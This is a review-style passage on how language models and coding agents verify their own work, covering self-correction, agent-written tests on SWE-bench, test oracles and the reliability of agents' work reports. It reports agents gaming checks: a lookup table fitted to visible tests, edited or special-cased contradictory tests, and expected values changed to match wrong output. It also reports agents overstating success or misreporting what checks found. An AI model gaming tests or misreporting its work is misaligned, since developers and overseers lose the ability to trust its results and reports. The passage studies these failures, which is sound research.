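They then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut off the reasoning just after that answer. They used instructions and examples to prompt the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have followed from a different choice, and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

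So the model could solve the problem in those 43 cases. The rate is far higher than the 4.3–10.8% for small models that saw their own errors in a user's message, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ are stronger models and received much more guidance. Chen, Wu and colleagues do not compare the result with a plain second attempt, which accounted for much of the improvement in the experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues. In addition, all 62 answers were wrong, and asking a model to explain an error suggests that there is one. Giving the models the same prompts after right answers would show how many right answers they abandon.

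DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ date from early 2025, and later models may check their work better. In the newer MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring made up a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones, which was not the case for DeepSeek-R1. But MiniMax-M2 still seldom looked for the cause of an error. The most recent models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are from early 2026, and Song's controlled experiments with them used only planted errors. None of this work measures how often the leading models of late 2026 miss mistakes of their own that they could recognize elsewhere.

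## Do coding agents solve more problems when they write tests?

Unlike a model that only rereads its own reasoning, a coding agent can run its program and see what happens. Whether this helps depends on what the agent runs and what it does with the result.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) divides the repair of a reported bug into separate steps. The agent finds the responsible code, edits it and validates the edit, usually by running tests. Some systems also write several candidate patches and choose one. To validate an edit, the agent can run regression tests, which the project's developers wrote to check that existing features still work. It can also write a reproduction test, which should fail on the original code because of the bug and pass once the bug is fixed.

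Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that the developers have already fixed. The benchmark records which tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, and which tests pass both times. The scoring program applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the code and runs both groups. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes. The agent's own tests don't count toward the score, so they can raise it only by leading to a better patch.

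### Models that write more tests do not solve more tasks

Chen, Peng and colleagues examined 3,000 recorded attempts, in which six models each tried all 500 tasks once. All six ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that gives the model a command line and advises it to test edge cases, but lets it decide how.

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
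| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 tasks and still ranked near the top. But the models differ in much more than their testing, so the ranking doesn't show how writing test files affects any one model. GPT-5.2 also tested in other ways. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2.0 test runs per task in 115 of GPT-5.2's attempts with mini-SWE-agent, compared with 10.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

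The counts that Chen, Peng and colleagues published imply that one model, DeepSeek, solved 63% of the tasks where it wrote a test file and 40% of those where it did not. Differences in task difficulty could explain this gap, as could attempts that ended early with neither a test nor a fix.

Agents ran their test files more often on the tasks they failed, but a similar share of runs ended in an error, 21.3% on failed tasks and 19.8% on solved ones. This measure is crude because an error can also come from a missing package or another command in the same step. Still, tests that reliably exposed wrong patches would probably have produced a larger difference.

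### Printing a value is not checking it

Agents' test files commonly contain assertions and print statements. An assertion stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value. Suppose a bug makes a program drop the last row of a ten-row table. The line `assert len(rows) == 10` fails until the bug is fixed. The line `print(len(rows))` displays 9, and the test finishes normally, as it would on correct code, so the agent catches the error only if it reads the 9 and knows that it should be 10.

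Chen, Peng and colleagues counted 44,196 prints and 8,796 assertions in the test files of the five models that wrote enough of them to compare. They left out prints of fixed text, such as headings. The ratio ranged from about three prints per assertion for Gemini 3 Pro to more than six for Kimi K2 Thinking. For each model, 70–78% of the prints displayed concrete values, such as a function's result or an object's field.

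Printing can help an agent when it doesn't yet know enough to write an assertion. An assertion needs an expected value, but early in a repair the agent may not know how the program arrives at a wrong value. Printing intermediate values can show where the calculation first goes wrong. Much of what looks like testing may therefore be investigation, which can improve a patch without catching an error in it.

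An agent can also check its work by printing a value and comparing it with what it expected. But it makes that comparison in its own reasoning and can get it wrong, as did the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents that mistook clear failures for success.

A passing test is better evidence if the agent has also seen it fail on the original code, because a test the agent has only seen pass may be unable to detect the bug. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches from 18 models that included changes to tests. In 52.0% of them, the last code edit that the fix needed came before the agent wrote any of the tests that remained in the patch. Only 8.7% of the records show a test failing before the fix and passing after it.

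Some of these tests could still detect errors. Of 1,962 small faults planted in the code, the agents' tests caught 102 that the benchmark's hidden tests missed.

### Telling agents to write tests, or not to

Chen, Peng and colleagues then reran four of the models on all 500 tasks with changed instructions, bringing the total to 5,000 attempts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek, which usually wrote test files, to write none, and removed the advice about edge cases.

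| Model | Instruction | Tasks where its test writing changed as asked | Newly solved | No longer solved | Change in total | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 27 | 27 | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 17 | 22 | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 43 | 56 | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 48 | 57 | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

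None of the four changes is statistically significant. Adding test files did not help GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, and removing them may have slightly hurt the other two models.

GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each instruction, but it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. The new tests may have helped on some tasks and misled the agent on others, but a model's results can also change when it tries the same task twice. DeepSeek's results suggest that this variation is large. Its outcome changed on 21% of the tasks where it stopped writing test files and on 21% of those where its test writing stayed the same.

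The experiment also shows that DeepSeek's gap between 63% and 40% greatly overstated the effect of the test files. If the files had caused that gap, removing them from 373 tasks should have reduced the number solved by about 86. The net loss was 21 on those tasks and nine over all 500. Even 21 may be too high an estimate of the harm, because those tasks were selected for having a test in the original attempt. If attempts that go badly tend to end without a test, that selection favors original attempts that went well.

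Skipping tests reduced token use much more clearly than it reduced the number of solved tasks. Without new test files, Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens per task and DeepSeek used 32.9% fewer. When GPT-5.2 had to write tests, it produced 19.8% more output but solved no more tasks.

Test files could still have value despite these results. The interval for Kimi includes a loss of up to 6.4 points, or 32 of the 500 tasks, and the benchmark is too small to rule out modest effects. Each model tried each task only once per instruction, and for three of the models the two sets of attempts used different versions of mini-SWE-agent. The models date from late 2025. They could still run the project's existing tests and type short checks into the command line, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files.

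### Forbidding agents to run the code

Lin and colleagues removed more of the agents' ability to test. They gave three coding agents 200 tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from a related set, SWE-bench Lite. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, the instructions forbade running tests or project scripts, and the packages the projects need were missing.

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 131 tasks when it could run code and 127 when it could not. Codex, running on GPT-5.2, solved 148 with execution and 147 without, and a much weaker open model solved 20 either way. Across the three agents, 29 tasks were solved only with execution and 24 only without it.

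Despite the ban, Claude Code still got a usable test result about 0.4 times per task, compared with about five times with free access. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright on 100 tasks, Claude Code solved 63 instead of 67. Running code could therefore still help slightly. Only one of the six comparisons between the two conditions was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points.

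The agents' behavior suggests why execution made so little difference. The two commercial agents finished 54–66% of their tasks with a single edit, so test results had no effect on most of their patches. When an agent failed a task both with and without execution, its own tests usually gave it no reason to keep working on the patch. Of the tasks in this group where the agent ran tests after editing, at least one run passed in 81% for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex.

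An agent that cannot run code may also do well on bugs in well-known Python projects because the model has probably seen much of that code in training. The result might differ for private software, or for problems such as slow performance that are hard to judge by reading the code.

### What newer agents do after the patch is right

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. Their study included two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In 80% of the GPT-6 Luna attempts that ever reached a correct patch, the first edit was already correct. In successful attempts, GPT-6 Luna took a median of six more steps after reaching a correct patch, and 55% of all such steps were verification. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the median was ten steps, over half of the typical successful attempt.

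Once a patch passes the hidden tests, further work cannot raise its score. In 4% of the GPT-6 Luna attempts that had reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. This share ranged from 1% to 8% across the models and benchmarks where it was measured. Testing could have helped more in the 20% of GPT-6 Luna's attempts where the first edit was wrong and a later one was right, but these counts don't show whether a failing test led to the repair.

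An agent cannot tell when its patch has become correct, so it has some reason to continue. Yang, Xue and colleagues found that the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the attempts where the agent had seen the project's own tests pass. Whether further work helped depended on the model. For every 100 patches changed after the tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B repaired about 12–14 more than it broke, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke about 20 more than it repaired.

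### Where better tests raised the total

Other experiments have found clear gains from tests. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built TestPrune, which selects a few regression tests relevant to a bug report. A language model first names the functions most likely to contain the bug and ten test files that may test them. TestPrune then records which lines each test runs and repeatedly picks the tests that cover the most lines not yet covered. On average it selects nine tests from suites of about 9,000 to 12,000, which cuts the running time from almost 24 minutes to 52 seconds.

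They first tried the tests in Agentless, a system that writes 40 candidate patches for each bug and uses tests to choose one. It keeps the patches that break the fewest regression tests, then prefers those that make a failing reproduction test pass, and settles ties by majority vote. Agentless already used its own tests to choose patches, so the experiment compares different sets of tests rather than comparing having tests with having none. The extra reproduction tests came from Otter, a separate system that writes them with a language model.

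| Tests used to choose a patch (SWE-bench Verified) | Solved with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Solved with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless's regression and reproduction tests | 50.8% | 38.8% |
| TestPrune's regression tests, Agentless's reproduction tests | 52.0% | 40.4% |
| TestPrune's regression tests, Otter's reproduction tests | 53.6% | 40.8% |
| TestPrune's regression tests, both sets of reproduction tests | 55.6% | 43.8% |

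The reported improvement of 9.4–12.9% is relative. With Claude, for example, a rise from 50.8% to 55.6% is 4.8 percentage points, or 9.4% of the starting figure. Across both models and both benchmarks, gains ranged from 3.0 to 5.0 points.

The selected regression tests alone added 1.2 and 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the gain came when model-written reproduction tests were added. These tests helped even though they were often invalid. With Claude and six Otter tests per task, at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in only 49.8% of tasks.

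TestPrune also helped two agents that write and revise a single patch. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents a command that runs the selected regression tests and told them to use it before and after editing. Trae Agent's success rate rose from 65.0% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-agent's rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Lite. Both gains are statistically significant. Trae Agent solved 43 tasks that it had failed without the command and failed 17 that it had solved, whereas GPT-5.2 gained 27 and lost 27.

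In one Django task, the agent first wrote a fix that worked for queries across several linked tables but broke queries across one link. With the selected tests, it found the mistake at step 51 and had a correct fix by step 57. Without them, it made the same mistake, noticed it at step 64, then spent more than 50 steps changing the code back and forth before submitting a wrong patch.

Some of the gain came from information in the tests rather than from catching errors. In another task, the agent used the name of a regression test to find the function that contained the bug, and learned from the test's code how to write a reproduction script. The tests could also mislead the agent. In most of the 17 tasks that Trae Agent lost, and the eight that SWE-agent lost, the selected tests did not cover the bug, they all passed, and the agent stopped too early.

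### Which tests, and how the agent uses them

TestPrune's results are consistent with the experiment with changed instructions, because the two used different tests in different ways. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had to write new tests from their own understanding of the bug, so a misunderstanding could affect both the patch and the test. TestPrune selects tests that the developers wrote before the bug report existed, based on the code each test runs. An agent choosing tests for itself can easily overlook one that its change will break if that test is in a distant file.

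Agentless also leaves less to the model's judgment, because a program compares the results and picks a patch. The model can't explain away a failure, and it doesn't need to repair a rejected patch because other candidates are ready. Even a weak check can help when a new candidate replaces a rejected one, as with the redraws in the small multiplication models. The models in these experiments were also older than GPT-5.2, and weaker first drafts leave more errors for tests to catch.

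Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, compared two kinds of help using a small open model on 100 tasks. When they told the agent to write tests before the fix, it still solved 31% of tasks, but its patches broke 9.94% of previously passing tests, up from 6.08%. When they also gave it a list of the existing tests related to each source file, its patches broke 1.82% of previously passing tests, and it solved 29% of tasks.

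Four patches account for most of the difference. They caused 683 of the 799 broken tests when the agent had only the instruction to write tests first. With the list, the agent submitted no patch for the same four tasks. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 33.3% in both conditions, so the experiment is weak evidence that the list helped the agent catch its errors.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when the assignment is to write tests, stronger models write fewer of them but aim them more precisely at gaps in the existing tests, so more tests are not necessarily better ones. How an agent prepares its tests can also matter. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that writes and runs tests for its own patches. With the model MiniMax-M3, the system solved 61% of the tasks in part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder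 benchmark, and 68% when it first had to reason explicitly about the inputs and the outputs they should produce.

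## When does a test repeat the mistake it should catch?

Every test needs a test oracle, which is the source of the expected result that the test compares with the program's output. It is often hard to know what a program should return, and software engineers call this the test-oracle problem.

Suppose a car-rental company charges for every calendar day, including the first and the last. A car rented from the 3rd to the 5th should cost three days, but a programmer overlooks the word "including" and writes:

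```python
def rental_days(first, last):
    return last - first          # should be last - first + 1

assert rental_days(3, 5) == 2    # passes, but the right answer is 3
```

The wrong 2 could have got into the test in two ways. The programmer may have run the function, seen 2 and copied it into the test, or may have worked out the expected value without looking at the code, but from the same misreading of the rule. Either way, the programmer writes the same line, which passes on the wrong function and fails on the right one. Hiding the code from whoever writes the test prevents copying but doesn't correct a misreading.

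Wrong code can also pass a test that contains no mistake. The line `assert rental_days(3, 5) > 0` passes for both versions of the function, so it can't expose the error. A programmer who can see a correct test that expects 3 can also pass it by adding a special case that returns 3 for only those dates, which leaves other rentals wrong.

An oracle can be an exact value, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, also lists properties of the result, relations between several runs, and human judgment. For example, splitting a rental in two should not change the total number of days, so `rental_days(3, 5)` should equal `rental_days(3, 3) + rental_days(4, 5)`. The faulty function gives 2 for the first expression and 0 + 1 for the second, which exposes the error even to someone who doesn't know that the correct answer is 3. But the relation has to be one that the faulty function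 violates. Returning the car a day later adds one day in both the correct and the faulty function, so a test of that relation would miss the error.

### Expected values copied from the code

Language models often treat what code does as what it should do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was worse at recognizing correct assertions when given faulty code. In one case it rejected a correct assertion because the faulty method returned −2, which the model took to be the intended result.

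In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured whether models detect fewer faults when they write tests in the same conversation as the code. They collected faulty model-written solutions to short programming tasks, favoring errors that were hard to expose, and had five models write tests for them. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. The models detected 25% of the faults when they wrote tests from the task description alone in a new conversation, but only about 14% when they wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code.

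Giving a model the description as well as the code hardly helped. Asking it to reason first or to verify its tests still left it behind a model given only the description. With verification questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but it detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests, but they detected it more frequently. Many of the other tests therefore probably used an input that triggered the fault but expected the wrong output, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine the expected values directly. Even without the code, the models missed three-quarters of the faults. They may have missed some because they made the same misreading of the description that produced the faulty solution, but weak tests would have the same effect.

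In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied a model that had only code to work from. They took 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, then wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct code. The table gives each share as a range across the three libraries.

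| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Meaning | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | The test enforces the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | The test is too weak to tell | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | The test is invalid | 15.9–37.0% |

In one SciPy change, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error.

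Many test-writing tools keep only tests that pass on the current code. In this experiment, that rule would discard every test that revealed a fault, and 11–29% of the remaining tests would enforce a fault. Such tests make the fault harder to remove because they fail when someone repairs the code. Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through up to 49 later changes to each library, and 83–91% still enforced their fault at the end.

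These rates apply only to tests written for faulty code. The faults were artificial, and the model was small and had no separate description of the intended behavior. An agent with a clear bug report has a better source for its tests' expected values, though Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that it may still rely on the code.

### Tests too weak to fail

A test with the right expected value can still miss an error if it uses the wrong input. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for a full set of tests for each. It ran the tests on a correct version of the application and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement.

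The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote tests of which 96.1% were valid, meaning they passed on the correct version. Together, these valid tests caught only 55.5% of the faulty versions. When the agent wrote the applications itself, they passed 91.8% of the reference tests. GPT-6 Astra did similarly at writing tests: 94.3% were valid, and those caught 50.1% of the faulty versions.

Giving agents a working copy of the correct application did not increase the share of faulty versions they caught. The main difficulty was therefore choosing what to test rather than working out the expected output. For example, one application had to accept several file paths, but a faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one path, so the faulty version passed. Claude Opus 5's test supplied two and caught the fault.

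The Django test for the flush function was weak in another way, because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling the function. The incorrect fix then failed the test, and the correct ones still passed.

Tests that come with a fix for slow software often can't detect whether the software became faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed in 582 projects. The agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. An ordinary test checks only whether the output is right, so a program that is as slow as before can still pass.

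A performance test needs a different oracle, such as a time limit. In one fix for the scheduling program Cal.com, an agent reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test that fails if a similar calculation takes more than 2 seconds. The old code would probably have failed this test.

Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 accepted performance fixes that had changed a test. Eighteen met the researchers' criterion for delivering the claimed improvement, and three improved performance by less than claimed. The other nine gave no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is too small and selective to give a failure rate for all 1,262 fixes, but it shows that projects accept some performance fixes that do not work. Projects were no more likely to accept a fix that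 included a test of any kind.

### Code fitted to visible tests

When an agent can see the tests, it can write code that satisfies them without solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then scored their programs on hidden tests that combined the same features.

One task was to write a compiler for the C language. In one run, the agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The program that chose between versions used the visible score, an incomplete measure of the outcome, so it selected the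 lookup table.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping feature could not find columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. That definition is too broad, since a program that is merely incomplete leaves the same gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point about programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones.

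*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by altering tests so that they contradicted the written specification. The models were told to follow the specification and report flawed tests, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, but only 2.9% of the altered short programming puzzles. OpenAI's models mostly added special cases for the altered tests, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests.

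On SWE-bench tasks with openly contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when its instructions let it stop and ask for human help. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Hidden tests usually expose hard-coded answers. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 solutions by a model trained with reinforcement learning and found that 56 contained memorized sample answers, while four more returned a constant or a crude guess. Of these 60 solutions, 59 failed all the hidden tests.

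Code can also fit the visible cases more loosely. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to improve other agents. Two of them used keywords to sort tasks into the categories they had seen and applied a ready-made procedure to each category. This raised the scores on visible cases by 8.1 and 59.4 points but lowered both scores on hidden cases by about 15 points.

### Good programmers are not always good testers

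*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) measured programming and test writing separately on finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. The method divides a structure into small elements and solves the equations that connect them. A program with a mistake in those equations can still run and give plausible results, so the choice of oracle (the source of a test's expected results) is especially important.

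Fifteen models attempted 17 tasks five times each. In one part they wrote the program, and in the other they wrote tests for it. They had to give a single answer without running any code. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty program the researchers had prepared for that task. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
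|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

The models rank differently in programming and testing. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in programming but eighth in testing, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranked eleventh in programming and third in testing. The two scores measure different things, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

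The contrast is sharper on individual tasks. Two tasks asked for a simulation of a bending plate and supplied some of the necessary functions. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all ten attempts, but none of its tests for these tasks succeeded. GPT-6 Astra never wrote a correct version of the functions that describe one type of triangular element, yet all its tests for them succeeded. This is possible because a test can check a known property of the result, which may be easier than computing the result.

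These scores concern faulty programs that the researchers chose. They do not show how well a model detects errors in its own code.

### Six ways that self-checks failed

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. They used two agent programs, a minimal one called SimpleAgent and a general-purpose one called OpenHands. The agents submitted incorrect code in 249 attempts, all of which included some checking.

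Three language models independently classified what was wrong with the agent's checks, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they did not fully agree. An attempt could belong to several categories.

| Problem | Failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Generic consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 treated general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as proof that a program was right |
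| Error shared by test and code | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
| Test changed to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed, and the untested version was wrong |
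| Ineffective assertions | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed |

Kimi K3 misinterpreted a parameter, just as the programmer misread the rental rule, and in each case the same misunderstanding determined both the code and the expected value. Kimi K3's changed stress value is a case of copying, because the agent started with a correct expected value and abandoned it when the program's output differed.

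Weak tests were much more common than either of these. Inadequate coverage and generic checks occurred together in 137 of the 249 attempts. Generic checks can expose some errors, as the rental example showed, but many wrong programs also pass them.

When an agent changes its code after the last test, even a good test provides no evidence about the final version. Fourteen of these 15 cases came from SimpleAgent. SimpleAgent allowed an agent to submit only if its latest run had finished without an error, but did not require the agent to submit the code from that run.

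The percentages describe only failed attempts, so they do not show how often checks fail. Suppose agents write 100 wrong drafts and their tests catch 90, which the agents then repair. If seven of the ten remaining drafts had inadequate test coverage, this problem would appear in 70% of the failures, even though the tests missed only 10% of the wrong drafts.

The analysis leaves out the agents' 677 successful attempts. Some of those may have succeeded because a test exposed an error in an earlier draft, and others may have had equally narrow tests but correct code. The judging models were also told that each submission was wrong and where its results differed from the correct ones. That information can make almost any set of tests that missed the error look inadequate.

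### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between two models, a coder and a tester. Both read the task description, but the tester did not see the coder's reasoning or source code. It received a compiled version of the program that it could run but not read. The tester wrote tests, kept them for later versions, and sent the coder written feedback with the names of the failing tests. Only the tester could approve the program for submission.

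This arrangement makes it harder for the tester to repeat the coder's reasoning, but both models can still misread the same description. The tester could also copy the program's output into a test as the expected result.

In one attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that simulates a rubber-like material, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and arrangements of elements, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which reduced the failures to four.

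Astra then ran a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount. A point inside the material should have moved with it, but it ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the problem to an incorrect derivative and fixed it. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and the researchers' own evaluation.

The researchers used five attempts per task to estimate how often three attempts would all succeed. The estimate was 88.8% with GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. It was 77.1% for Claude Opus 5 working alone in SimpleAgent.

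Hamdi and colleagues call the two-model experiment exploratory, and the difference between 88.8% and 77.1% does not measure the value of a separate tester because the comparison involves different models. The researchers did not run Astra or Fable alone as an agent. Fable had already scored 79.4% with single answers and without running code, so stronger models could account for much of the difference. The pair also cost more to run ($65.72 against $38.54 for all 85 attempts), and the researchers designed the arrangement after analyzing failures on the same 17 tasks. A fair test would give one agent and a coder–tester pair the same models and amount of computation.

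Being better at writing tests did not clearly make a model a better partner. Astra had done far better than Fable when both wrote tests in a single answer, but the pair with Fable as tester scored higher. That pair submitted six wrong programs in 85 attempts and the other submitted ten, but this difference is small and also reflects the change of coder. The tester had approved the wrong program in all 16 cases.

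## When an agent reports that it verified its work, did it?

Developers who delegate a task to a coding agent often read only its final report. If the agent writes that all tests pass, they may accept the change without running anything themselves. Whether they can rely on the report depends partly on how good the tests are and partly on whether the agent ran them on the work it delivered.

### Comparing the claim with the record

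Suppose an agent repairs the car-rental function from the earlier example and reports, "I tested the rental calculation and it works." The trajectory, the full record of what the agent did and saw, can show four different things.

| Case | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|
| The check ran and supports the claim | After its last edit to the function, the agent ran a test of rental lengths, which passed |
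| It ran on an earlier version | The test passed, and then the agent edited the function again |
| It ran but tested something else | After the last edit, the agent ran only the tests for the booking form |
| It never ran | The agent gave no test command, or the command stopped before any test began |

A reviewer can tell these apart by finding the last edit that could affect the claimed behavior, looking for a later check, working out which code that check ran, and reading its output. The order of commands isn't always enough, because a test that runs after the last edit can still use a copy of the code without that edit.

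*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends storing every test result with the exact version of the code, the test program and the environment. A pass for one version then doesn't count for the next, however small the change. If nobody can tell whether the check ran on the intended version, the result is "indeterminate", and the remedy is to rerun the check rather than reject the work.

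The record should also include every attempt. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of their automated builds without changing the code, and about 68% of those builds gave a different result. If an agent reruns an unreliable test until it passes and reports only the pass, the report is true but is weaker evidence than it seems.

### False claims that agents admitted

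Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They started with 1,221 passages that other researchers had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting and kept only cases where a user had challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims. For 56 of them, the record did not show the state of the work clearly enough to establish what was wrong. They sorted the other 339 into four types, with a few claims belonging to more than one.

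| Type | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported that all changes were in place, but it had updated only one of the page's forms |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
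| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Several of the 11 narrower subtypes describe ways a claim of verification can fail. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of something further. One agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

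In another 12 claims, agents credited work or results to the wrong version. After sending out a fix, one agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

In 21 claims, the agent misreported what a check had found. One agent ran a program that looks for formatting errors and kept only the line of output showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. The program prints that line even when it finds errors, but the agent reported "All clean". A later run found an error.

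Any claim about a test that never ran would be among the 13 claims that misstated the agent's actions. That category also covers edits and other actions, so the study does not show how many of the claimed tests never ran.

Many of the false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". A reviewer who only confirmed that the tests had run would have accepted the report.

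### Why admitted errors give no rate

These 339 claims cannot show how often agents make false claims, because the selection left out the accurate reports. It also left out false claims that users did not notice or agents did not admit.

The selection can also distort each error type's share of the sample. Suppose agents make 100 false claims that a feature works and 100 false claims that they ran a test. Users discover 40 of the broken features by trying them, but only five of the missing tests, since code can work without having been tested. If the agents admit all of these errors, the sample will contain eight times as many false claims about features as about tests, although agents make both equally often. Overstated success may therefore be so prominent partly because users easily notice it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors errors that users notice and agents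 admit.

To estimate frequency, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of conversations and took one report from each. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. This is much better evidence that the problem is common, but the count includes every kind of claim about the work, not just claims of verification. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, and a report from a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one from a short conversation. They therefore do not treat 37.2% as a rate for the whole collection.

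They did not count a claim as unsupported just because the agent had run no test for it. For example, they accepted one agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

### Detecting false claims from the record

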